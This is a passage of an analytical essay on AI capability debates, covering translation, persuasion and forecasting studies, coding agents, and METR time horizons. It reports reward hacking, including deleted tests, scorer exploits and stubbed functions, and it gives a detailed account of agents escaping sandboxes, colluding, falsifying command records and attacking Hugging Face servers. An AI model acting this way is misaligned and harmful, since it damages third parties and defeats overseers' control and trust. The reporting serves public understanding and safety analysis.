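Bender also distinguishes several meanings of "generalisation". It can mean that a system works on new data of the kind it was trained on. It can mean that a learning method works for many tasks, although engineers have to train a separate system for each, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. It can also mean learning as flexibly as a person, which some researchers hope a machine will do, though she regards their claims as unsupported. A language model is one trained system that performs many tasks, whether or not it learns as people do, so it fits none of these meanings well.

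In 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested how far skills carry over between tasks within such a system. They sorted about 60 sets of language tasks into groups, such as translation and answering questions about a text. They trained a model to follow instructions on all the groups except one, then tested it on the group they had left out. Without seeing any worked examples, it beat GPT-3, a larger model without this training, on 20 of 25 sets. The same training made their smaller models worse on the omitted group. Carrying skills over therefore seemed to depend on a model's size, and today's models are generally far more capable than any of those.

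More recently, people have put ordinary commercial models to unusual uses. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, turned such models into political advocates and then a charity fundraiser by changing their written instructions. Forecasting programs also use general models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that the choice of underlying model mattered most to how well entries did in the platform's first four quarterly tournaments. Simple programs that prompted a leading model for one answer finished in the top five. As companies improved those models for general use, the models' forecasts improved too.

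AI systems do not forecast equally well on all types of question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime, than on plain ones. Experts he spoke to still thought AI systems were worse than the top human forecasters on conditional questions.

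Bender's other reason for doubt is that people easily mistake fluent text for ability. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA held conversations by following a few simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could swap the pronouns and reply, "What makes you think I hate you?" Bender suspects that people who credit language models with reasoning are making a similar mistake. This possibility is a good reason to prefer tests with a result outside the conversation, such as whether a translator still has work, whether a listener gives away money, or whether a predicted event happens.

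### Seventy years of machine translation

Translation is the longest-running of these tests. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had chosen the sentences to suit it. One of them predicted that machine translation might be practical within three to five years.

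Researchers did not reach that goal by adding more words and rules. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained why with the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that a pen can be an enclosure for a small child and that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, and grammar rules don't cover that. In 1966 a committee of American scientists reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Bender recounts that the US government then sharply cut its funding for AI research.

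From about 1990, researchers built programs that learned to translate by counting which phrases tended to correspond in documents people had already translated, such as parliamentary records. In 2016 Google began replacing this method with a neural network that took in a whole sentence before translating it. The company said the change cut errors by about 60% on average for several major language pairs, though its test used isolated, simple sentences. A year later, Google researchers trying to improve translation invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

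In a 2025 study, *Lost in Translation*, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes measured how machine translation affected translators' jobs. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023, using searches for Google Translate to estimate its use in each. Where use rose by one percentage point more, employment of translators grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. Over the whole period, this came to about 28,000 fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. Advertisements for jobs requiring foreign languages also grew more slowly in places with heavier use.

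The number of translators and interpreters in the United States nevertheless rose over those years. The missing 28,000 are mostly people who were never hired, like the clerks in Weinberg's computerised offices. The comparison isn't a true experiment, since places where people often search for Google Translate may also differ in immigration, tourism or trade. American statistics also count interpreters, who work with speech, together with translators, who work with text, so growth in hospital and court interpreting could hide a fall in written translation.

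Most of the period also came before ChatGPT. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members about generative AI. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work to it, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages probably overstate the damage to the profession. But even Narayanan and Kapoor, who think most professionals have gained modestly from AI, name translators and copywriters as exceptions with substantial job losses.

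Falling pay can be easier to miss than falling employment. Many agencies now machine-translate a text and pay a translator a lower rate per word to correct it. The translator keeps the job and the final say over the wording, but spends the day fixing clumsy sentences instead of writing their own.

### The two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think few tasks outside games leave a machine much room to surpass people, and they chose forecasting and persuasion as tests. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, least of all when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

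The second prediction is much narrower than a claim that AI won't become more persuasive than people. An experiment has to test whether people can be persuaded to do something that harms them. To explain this, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an earlier test in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so the test did not show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

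They also admitted that the predictions needed more precision. They did not know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a person's limited patience when trying to persuade a stranger, and that allowance has turned out to be important.

### Persuasion against champions and professionals

Machines were not always good at persuasion. In 2019 IBM's debating system, Project Debater, argued for subsidising preschools against the champion debater Harish Natarajan. According to *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, audience support for the machine's side fell from 79% to 62% during the debate, while support for Natarajan's side rose from 13% to 30%. Yet 58% of the audience thought the machine had provided the more enriching content, compared with 20% for Natarajan.

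Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. They discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

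To give the human side a good chance, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the ten proposals, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive 10%, and hired 19 professional canvassers, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more conversations in their careers.

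| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which was small enough to be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI's average.

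The AI's advantage came from writing more. Debaters wrote 54-word replies in about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of true claims did. Participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

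The advantage may therefore not hold in some other settings. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster than these debaters. The lead might also shrink in a spoken conversation, which is how canvassers normally work, because neither a person nor an AI can speak 300 words in a second. Voters at home can also stop reading at any time, whereas the participants were paid to continue.

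Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The fourth experiment measured an action by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the comparison group, and the AI by about 21 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation four and a half months later.

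These results refute a broader claim that many people would have made in 2025, that experts at persuasion would do about as well as a chatbot. They do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded. Changing one's mind about a policy is not an action and may not be against one's interest. Giving a few pence to help children does count as an action, but it costs at most a twentieth of the £20 that Narayanan and Kapoor had already called too weak a test.

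The critique *AI is not normal technology*, published shortly before the persuasion study, argues that the prediction is failing and cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are a serious reason to worry about what chatbots can do to vulnerable people, but they can't settle whether the prediction is right, because it compares AI with trained humans and nobody knows how often a manipulative person in the same position would have done the same harm.

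It is hard to think of an ethical experiment that could settle the question, since researchers can't try to talk people out of their savings to compare a machine with a con artist. The best evidence may have to come from records of real fraud, where criminals already use both machines and human con artists. The study does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor treated human slowness as unimportant for most tasks, but it accounted for the whole difference in these conversations.

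### Forecasting against superforecasters

Forecasting is easier to test because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Researchers often use the Brier score, which for one question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an election winner a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and would have scored 0.49 if that candidate had lost. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records over many questions.

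Superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI models in 2025. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) gave leading models 464 questions from Metaculus. The models seemed to beat the average of the site's ordinary users but did significantly worse than superforecasters. That October, the best model on ForecastBench, another test, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

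By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed on ForecastBench, which is run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

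Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says the results fit parity better than a machine victory. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions, a method that becomes less reliable every year. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

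Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, raised a more fundamental objection in *Not So Fast*. It said the people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally work in teams and revise constantly. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but Narayanan and Kapoor's wording supports it on this point. They predicted that AI would not outperform people, "particularly teams", and ForecastBench compared AI with individuals.

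Copying is another problem. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from time series such as share prices and economic statistics, where a computer's ability to look things up gives it an advantage. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already put a probability on the event. Entrants see that probability, and a program can score well by repeating it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, found that 442 of the entrants had done worse than the probability they were shown and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters had not beaten it either, so this is a criticism of the test as much as of the machines.

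In four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, Metaculus set a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best bots on the same questions. On a scale where zero means a tie, the bots scored about −11, −9, −18 and −20. The professionals won all four contests, though one of the results could have been chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they were still ahead of every individual bot in May 2026. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

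On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants had to forecast, for example, the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning bot alone, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

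The cup is a weaker test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than the headlines suggested. Entrants choose to take part and may not include the world's best forecasters. Only some of the questions were about geopolitics, and none covered more than four months. Points went to whoever stayed closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour. While the cup was still under way, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such tournaments were more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

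The forecasting prediction that Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025 still holds as worded, but it is much closer to being refuted than it was then. An AI system would refute it by clearly beating a team of professional forecasters on geopolitical questions, with the team allowed to use AI tools. Human forecasters already use language models for research, so such a team can improve as the models do.

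The dispute would then be over the word "meaningfully". In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander roughly estimates how much a far better forecaster would add. He calculates that if a market dominated by skilled people gives an event a 50% chance and the event later happens, the best possible AI might on average have given it between 54% and 62%. He finds that exciting, but a sceptic could call it a small correction. Some critics think this limited room for improvement makes forecasting a bad test. According to AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, AI could become wildly superhuman at most things and still not at forecasting, so a tie there would be little evidence of whether AI is a normal technology.

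Neither prediction covers price, which may matter more than accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Cheap forecasts may create new demand, as cheap calculation seems to have done. A charity or town council that would never have hired a forecasting team can now get daily estimates of how likely a flood or strike is. A campaign can likewise hold a million patient conversations that it could never have paid canvassers to have.

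Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers so far because they can act on a forecast at once, says an executive at the forecasting start-up Preseen in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Another start-up, Mantic, has worked for the British government. FutureSearch still employs a human superforecaster, Tom Liptay. Its co-founder says Liptay is "not secure in his job" and knows the machines will surpass him.

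## Coding: when the machine's output is itself a machine

A computer carries out a program's instructions whether or not anyone has read them, whereas a forecast or an argument has no effect until somebody acts on it. A program can send money, delete files or write another program. A language model that writes good code can therefore act outside the conversation, and it can also test much of its own work.

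### How a coding agent works

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but has charged a customer for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A programmer describes the fault to a coding agent. The language model inside the agent can only produce text, so an ordinary program runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model first writes a command to search the shop's files for the word "delivery". One file makes delivery free if `total > 50`, and the model changes this to `total >= 50`, meaning 50 or more.

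Next the model runs the project's tests, which are short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. One test fails, and the error message points to a second file, where the program that prints invoices has its own copy of the old rule. The model corrects that file too and runs the tests again, and they all pass.

A 2023 chatbot could have suggested the first change, but the programmer would have had to find the right file, paste in the new line and track down the invoice problem alone. The agent does better largely because it receives the result of each step before choosing the next, so it can recover from a mistake that would have spoiled an answer written in one go.

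### Rewarding a model for passing tests

Tests also suit reinforcement learning, because engineers can reward a model for every program that passes, without having to read the code, as they do with proofs that pass Lean. But Lean checks that a theorem holds in every case it covers, while tests try only the cases somebody thought of. If the tests for the delivery charge use orders of £40, £50 and £60, a program that stores the three correct charges will pass and may still get £55 wrong. Training would reward that program too, which makes the model more likely to write others like it.

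Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is older than language models. About ten years ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. Coding models have deleted the tests they failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*. The article also cites 2025 research by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, in which telling a model not to cheat made almost no difference.

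More capable models find less obvious shortcuts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing software, used it to copy the original package, and received a high reward. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, it had briefly considered whether this was allowed.

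### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of progress in coding is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length here indicates difficulty, not how long the agent takes, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

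To find the length of a task, METR generally pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written as

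p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If an agent has a horizon of one hour and β is 1, it has an 80% chance of finishing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of finishing a four-hour one.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
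| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least eight times in three years, or about once every four and a half months.

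METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks were at most 16 hours long, and a model that completes nearly all of them leaves too few failures to show where the curve should fall. METR also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider the figures robust. The time horizon therefore shows very fast progress up to the spring of 2026, but not whether the pace has changed since.

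A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace a programmer for two working days. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people who set the times were new to each task, so they were closer to a freelancer on the first day than to an employee who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

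A model with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely give it the first group, but there is no way to identify those tasks beforehand.

### More code, but not as many more products

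In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 developers, who brought 246 tasks from their ordinary work on projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reported that they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, so programmers' own impressions of their productivity deserve little trust.

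That result is now out of date. In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. METR doubted these numbers because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. The true gain may well have been larger.

Later studies found much more activity. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposals to add a change to a shared project) reached 2.09 times the baseline. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang also looked at the software that users receive. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.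 With a 180% increase, there was more than twice as much coding activity per release as before.

Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divides a programmer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and fitting it into a customer's systems. He estimates that writing and debugging made up only about a third of the work, so even instant coding would leave the other two thirds. In the delivery example, somebody has to decide whether the £50 applies before or after a discount. Somebody also has to understand the code well enough to answer for it when the invoices are wrong, and that takes longer if there is more code.

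Unreliable agents also give people more to check. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time can do those tasks alone, but if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time, a person has to check everything it does.

Download counts may understate the benefit, though. Narayanan himself speculates that as code becomes easier to produce, people will make software for a single person or team, and a program written for one accountant's invoices won't show up in those counts. People also have limited time to try new programs, however good they are.

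Narayanan says that the number of software engineers has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, as each better tool made more software worth writing. He also reports that in every case he and his colleagues examined, companies that blamed layoffs on AI were under financial pressure. But the computerised offices of the 1950s showed that layoffs don't reflect a technology's whole effect on jobs. A company can also stop hiring young programmers.

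### Half a million lines in eleven days

The gain can be enormous under the right conditions. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, outside a browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which the programmer must make sure the program releases memory it no longer needs. A program that releases the same memory twice can crash, and one that never releases unneeded memory gradually uses up the computer's supply. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program can run.

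Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to move it to Rust by hand, working on nothing else. He says the team would never have done that. In May 2026 he tried the move with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Other agents worked out when the program could safely release each piece of data. Sumner tested the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

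At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another made the corrections. This separation caught plausible-looking errors that the Rust compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

Two minutes into the main run, agents sharing a folder began to undo each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. The agents finished a first version in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but Sumner said "absolutely none of it worked yet". About 16,000 errors stopped it from compiling into a program a computer could run.

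When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with stubs, which compile but do none of the functions' work. This followed the instruction without serving its purpose, much as a model can pass a weak test. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within hours the agents stopped writing stubs.

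The agents then worked through Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed every test on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged it into the project. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code.

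The tests missed 19 faults that the port introduced, by Sumner's count, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig runs a certain kind of check in every version of the program, but Rust removes the equivalent check from the version that users receive. A programmer had placed a necessary step inside the check, so Rust removed that step too. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs, and after 2,000 repetitions of one common job it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version.

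Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, so he is not a neutral source, but others can check much of his account. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust files, which confirmed that the new Bun was already in wide use. Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux, but Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change.

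The conditions were unusually good. The old program described exactly what the new one should do. The tests were in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and the supervisor had written the first version himself. The port was a form of machine translation in which a computer could run the result and compare it with the original, a check that isn't available to a team designing a new product.

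*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that planners should revise forecasts of slow progress once AI systems autonomously complete software projects of several weeks. The work on Bun was easily large enough to meet this test, but it wasn't autonomous, because Sumner watched the agents for most of the eleven days, read their output and changed their instructions when they went wrong.

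He also could not read all of the more than one million lines that the change added. He judged it by reading many of them beside the old code, checking that the reviewing agents caught real faults, and confirming that the tests had run. He still decided whether to merge, but machines now did much of the checking behind that decision.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Sumner's agents stayed within the project, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI went outside theirs. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

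The agents found a way to leave one another messages through a service inside OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used this message board to help one another cheat. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Within hours they had learned how to find the hidden code for any task without solving the task.

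That should have been enough to cheat successfully. But some agents had reached the internet and read the published description of ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scoring program would reject an improperly obtained code. Many then tried to trick the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, most often to learn how the scorer worked. They broke into dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the code, so these efforts could not have improved their scores.

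Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It announced the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack, after noticing that they had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research systems.

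Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, and two researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. They found that some agents deliberately ended their own attempts, risking failure, to gather information for the group. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of what a command did, though the examples the investigators saw were obvious trials. The agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the automatic scorer. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards from the investigation.

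OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and attributed it partly to training. During one training run for the model mainly responsible, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and the process rewarded them. The agents also rarely gave up. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents adopted goals from one another without asking whether they had any authority.

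### An engineering failure or a new kind of technology?

Many security specialists saw an old problem in the Hugging Face incident. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that every supposedly isolated agent could reach a shared service with a network connection. Engineers have known for decades that sandboxes leak, he writes, so they design modern web browsers on the assumption that the sandbox will fail and put further defences behind it. The security company Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also blames management. The record supports them, since an OpenAI team had noticed both messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

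OpenAI's later tests are the best evidence that ordinary safeguards would have helped. With the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT customers, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures of this kind. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitors, so this test was easier than catching something unfamiliar. The monitoring also works only if models continue to write down what they are about to do.

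The other reading rests on what the agents did once they had the opportunity. They set up a message board, divided the work and attacked another company without being told to do any of it, whereas a faulty calculator only gives wrong answers. One agent noted in its chain of thought that its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, so the same instructions led to different behavior.

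Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, describes the breach as a model "doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated". Nobody did anticipate it, but it is hard to accept that the model was doing what it was told when several agents had written that the attack was outside their task. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues that the agents were poorly restricted and just followed a logical path to an outside server, and that alarmed commentators had believed the industry's own story. He is right that AI companies gain from making their products sound powerful. But the agents did face restrictions, and they got past them using previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face, the victim, had also reported the attack before OpenAI claimed responsibility for it.

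The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took a middle position in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. Soon after the first announcement, he wrote that the system had not formed a goal of its own and was only trying to cheat on a test, but he still considered the attack a wake-up call. The transcripts have since complicated his point, because some agents put their own tasks aside to gain access and information for what they called the "swarm". Even those goals grew out of the test, and there is no sign that the agents pursued anything unconnected with it.

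Poor security mostly explains how the agents got out, and training why they tried. A company could fix its security with standard methods and still have a model that looks for the next gap. This is presumably why the researchers cited by Axios think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

The attack was a much smaller loss of control than AI 2027 describes. OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the model, and people remained in charge. But for about eleven days, until a security alert on 19 July, no one was directing the agents or knew what they were doing. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard", because one of the richest AI companies failed at it while testing its models for the very skill used in the attack. It doesn't refute their claim that people can control such systems by ordinary means,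 because OpenAI had left many of those means switched off.

The word "tool" has also become less useful. A coding agent is a tool in that somebody starts it for a purpose and can stop it, but while it runs it can choose intermediate goals that its user would have forbidden. Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the lifting, but this comparison fits OpenAI's case in July less well than Sumner's in May.

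### Is coding a special case?

Sceptics also object to drawing large conclusions from coding because code is an unusually regular use of language. A programming language has a strict grammar, a computer can run each attempt, and models can learn from vast amounts of public code on the internet. A eulogy or a peace negotiation has none of these advantages. On this view, programmers see AI transform their own work and wrongly assume that it must transform everyone else's too.

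The objection is right about how fast the skill will transfer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth similar to that in software in other work, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, but from very different starting points. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Narayanan likewise thinks AI is still much better at tasks with checkable results. A 16-hour horizon in programming therefore doesn't imply a 16-hour horizon in nursing or diplomacy.

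But a model's skill at coding can matter to other work even if the skill doesn't transfer. Banks, hospitals and power companies run on software, whereas they never depended on chess. An accountant who would not trust a language model to add up a thousand invoices can ask it to write a program that adds them, then test the program on last year's accounts. A model that is good only at code can therefore still take over the routine parts of many other jobs. Because so much work depends on software, mistakes and attacks also do more damage, as Hugging Face discovered.

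Even within programming, only part of the work is regular. Bun's tests could show that the new program behaved like the old one, but not whether the change was worth making. Sumner decided that himself, based on years of fixing the same crashes. The people who build coding agents also use them to write the software that trains and tests language models.

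## AI that does AI research

If coding agents help build a model that is better at research, that model can do more of the work of building the next one. This kind of loop is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. The transformative view depends on the loop being strong enough to keep speeding up, with machines doing most of the thinking.

Both sides treat AI that does AI research as the deciding case. It drives the plot of *AI 2027*. In his July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan argued that the framework of AI as Normal Technology holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. Experts disagree about how likely that is. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants saw automated AI research as a possible source of major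 strategic surprise, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Some of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses the term for research that needs no human intervention. Others use it for any feedback from one model to the next, as METR pointed out in a July 2026 note. So one person can say that it has begun and another that it hasn't, and both can be right.

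### What Narayanan concedes

O'Reilly earlier quoted Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would not be an exception to the slow spread of technology. By July 2026, Narayanan had conceded that it might make AI's future effects look very different from past ones, but he still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan's reason is that a laboratory milestone affects only the first of the four stages in the causal chain he and Kapoor describe. Early users still have to learn what a new product is good for. Programmers first tried "vibe coding", describing what they wanted and letting the model write the code, and found it a poor way to make software for customers. Narayanan thinks the last stage, in which whole organisations adapt, takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering. If a company automated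 its own research tomorrow, hospitals would still have the same records, staff and legal duties as today.

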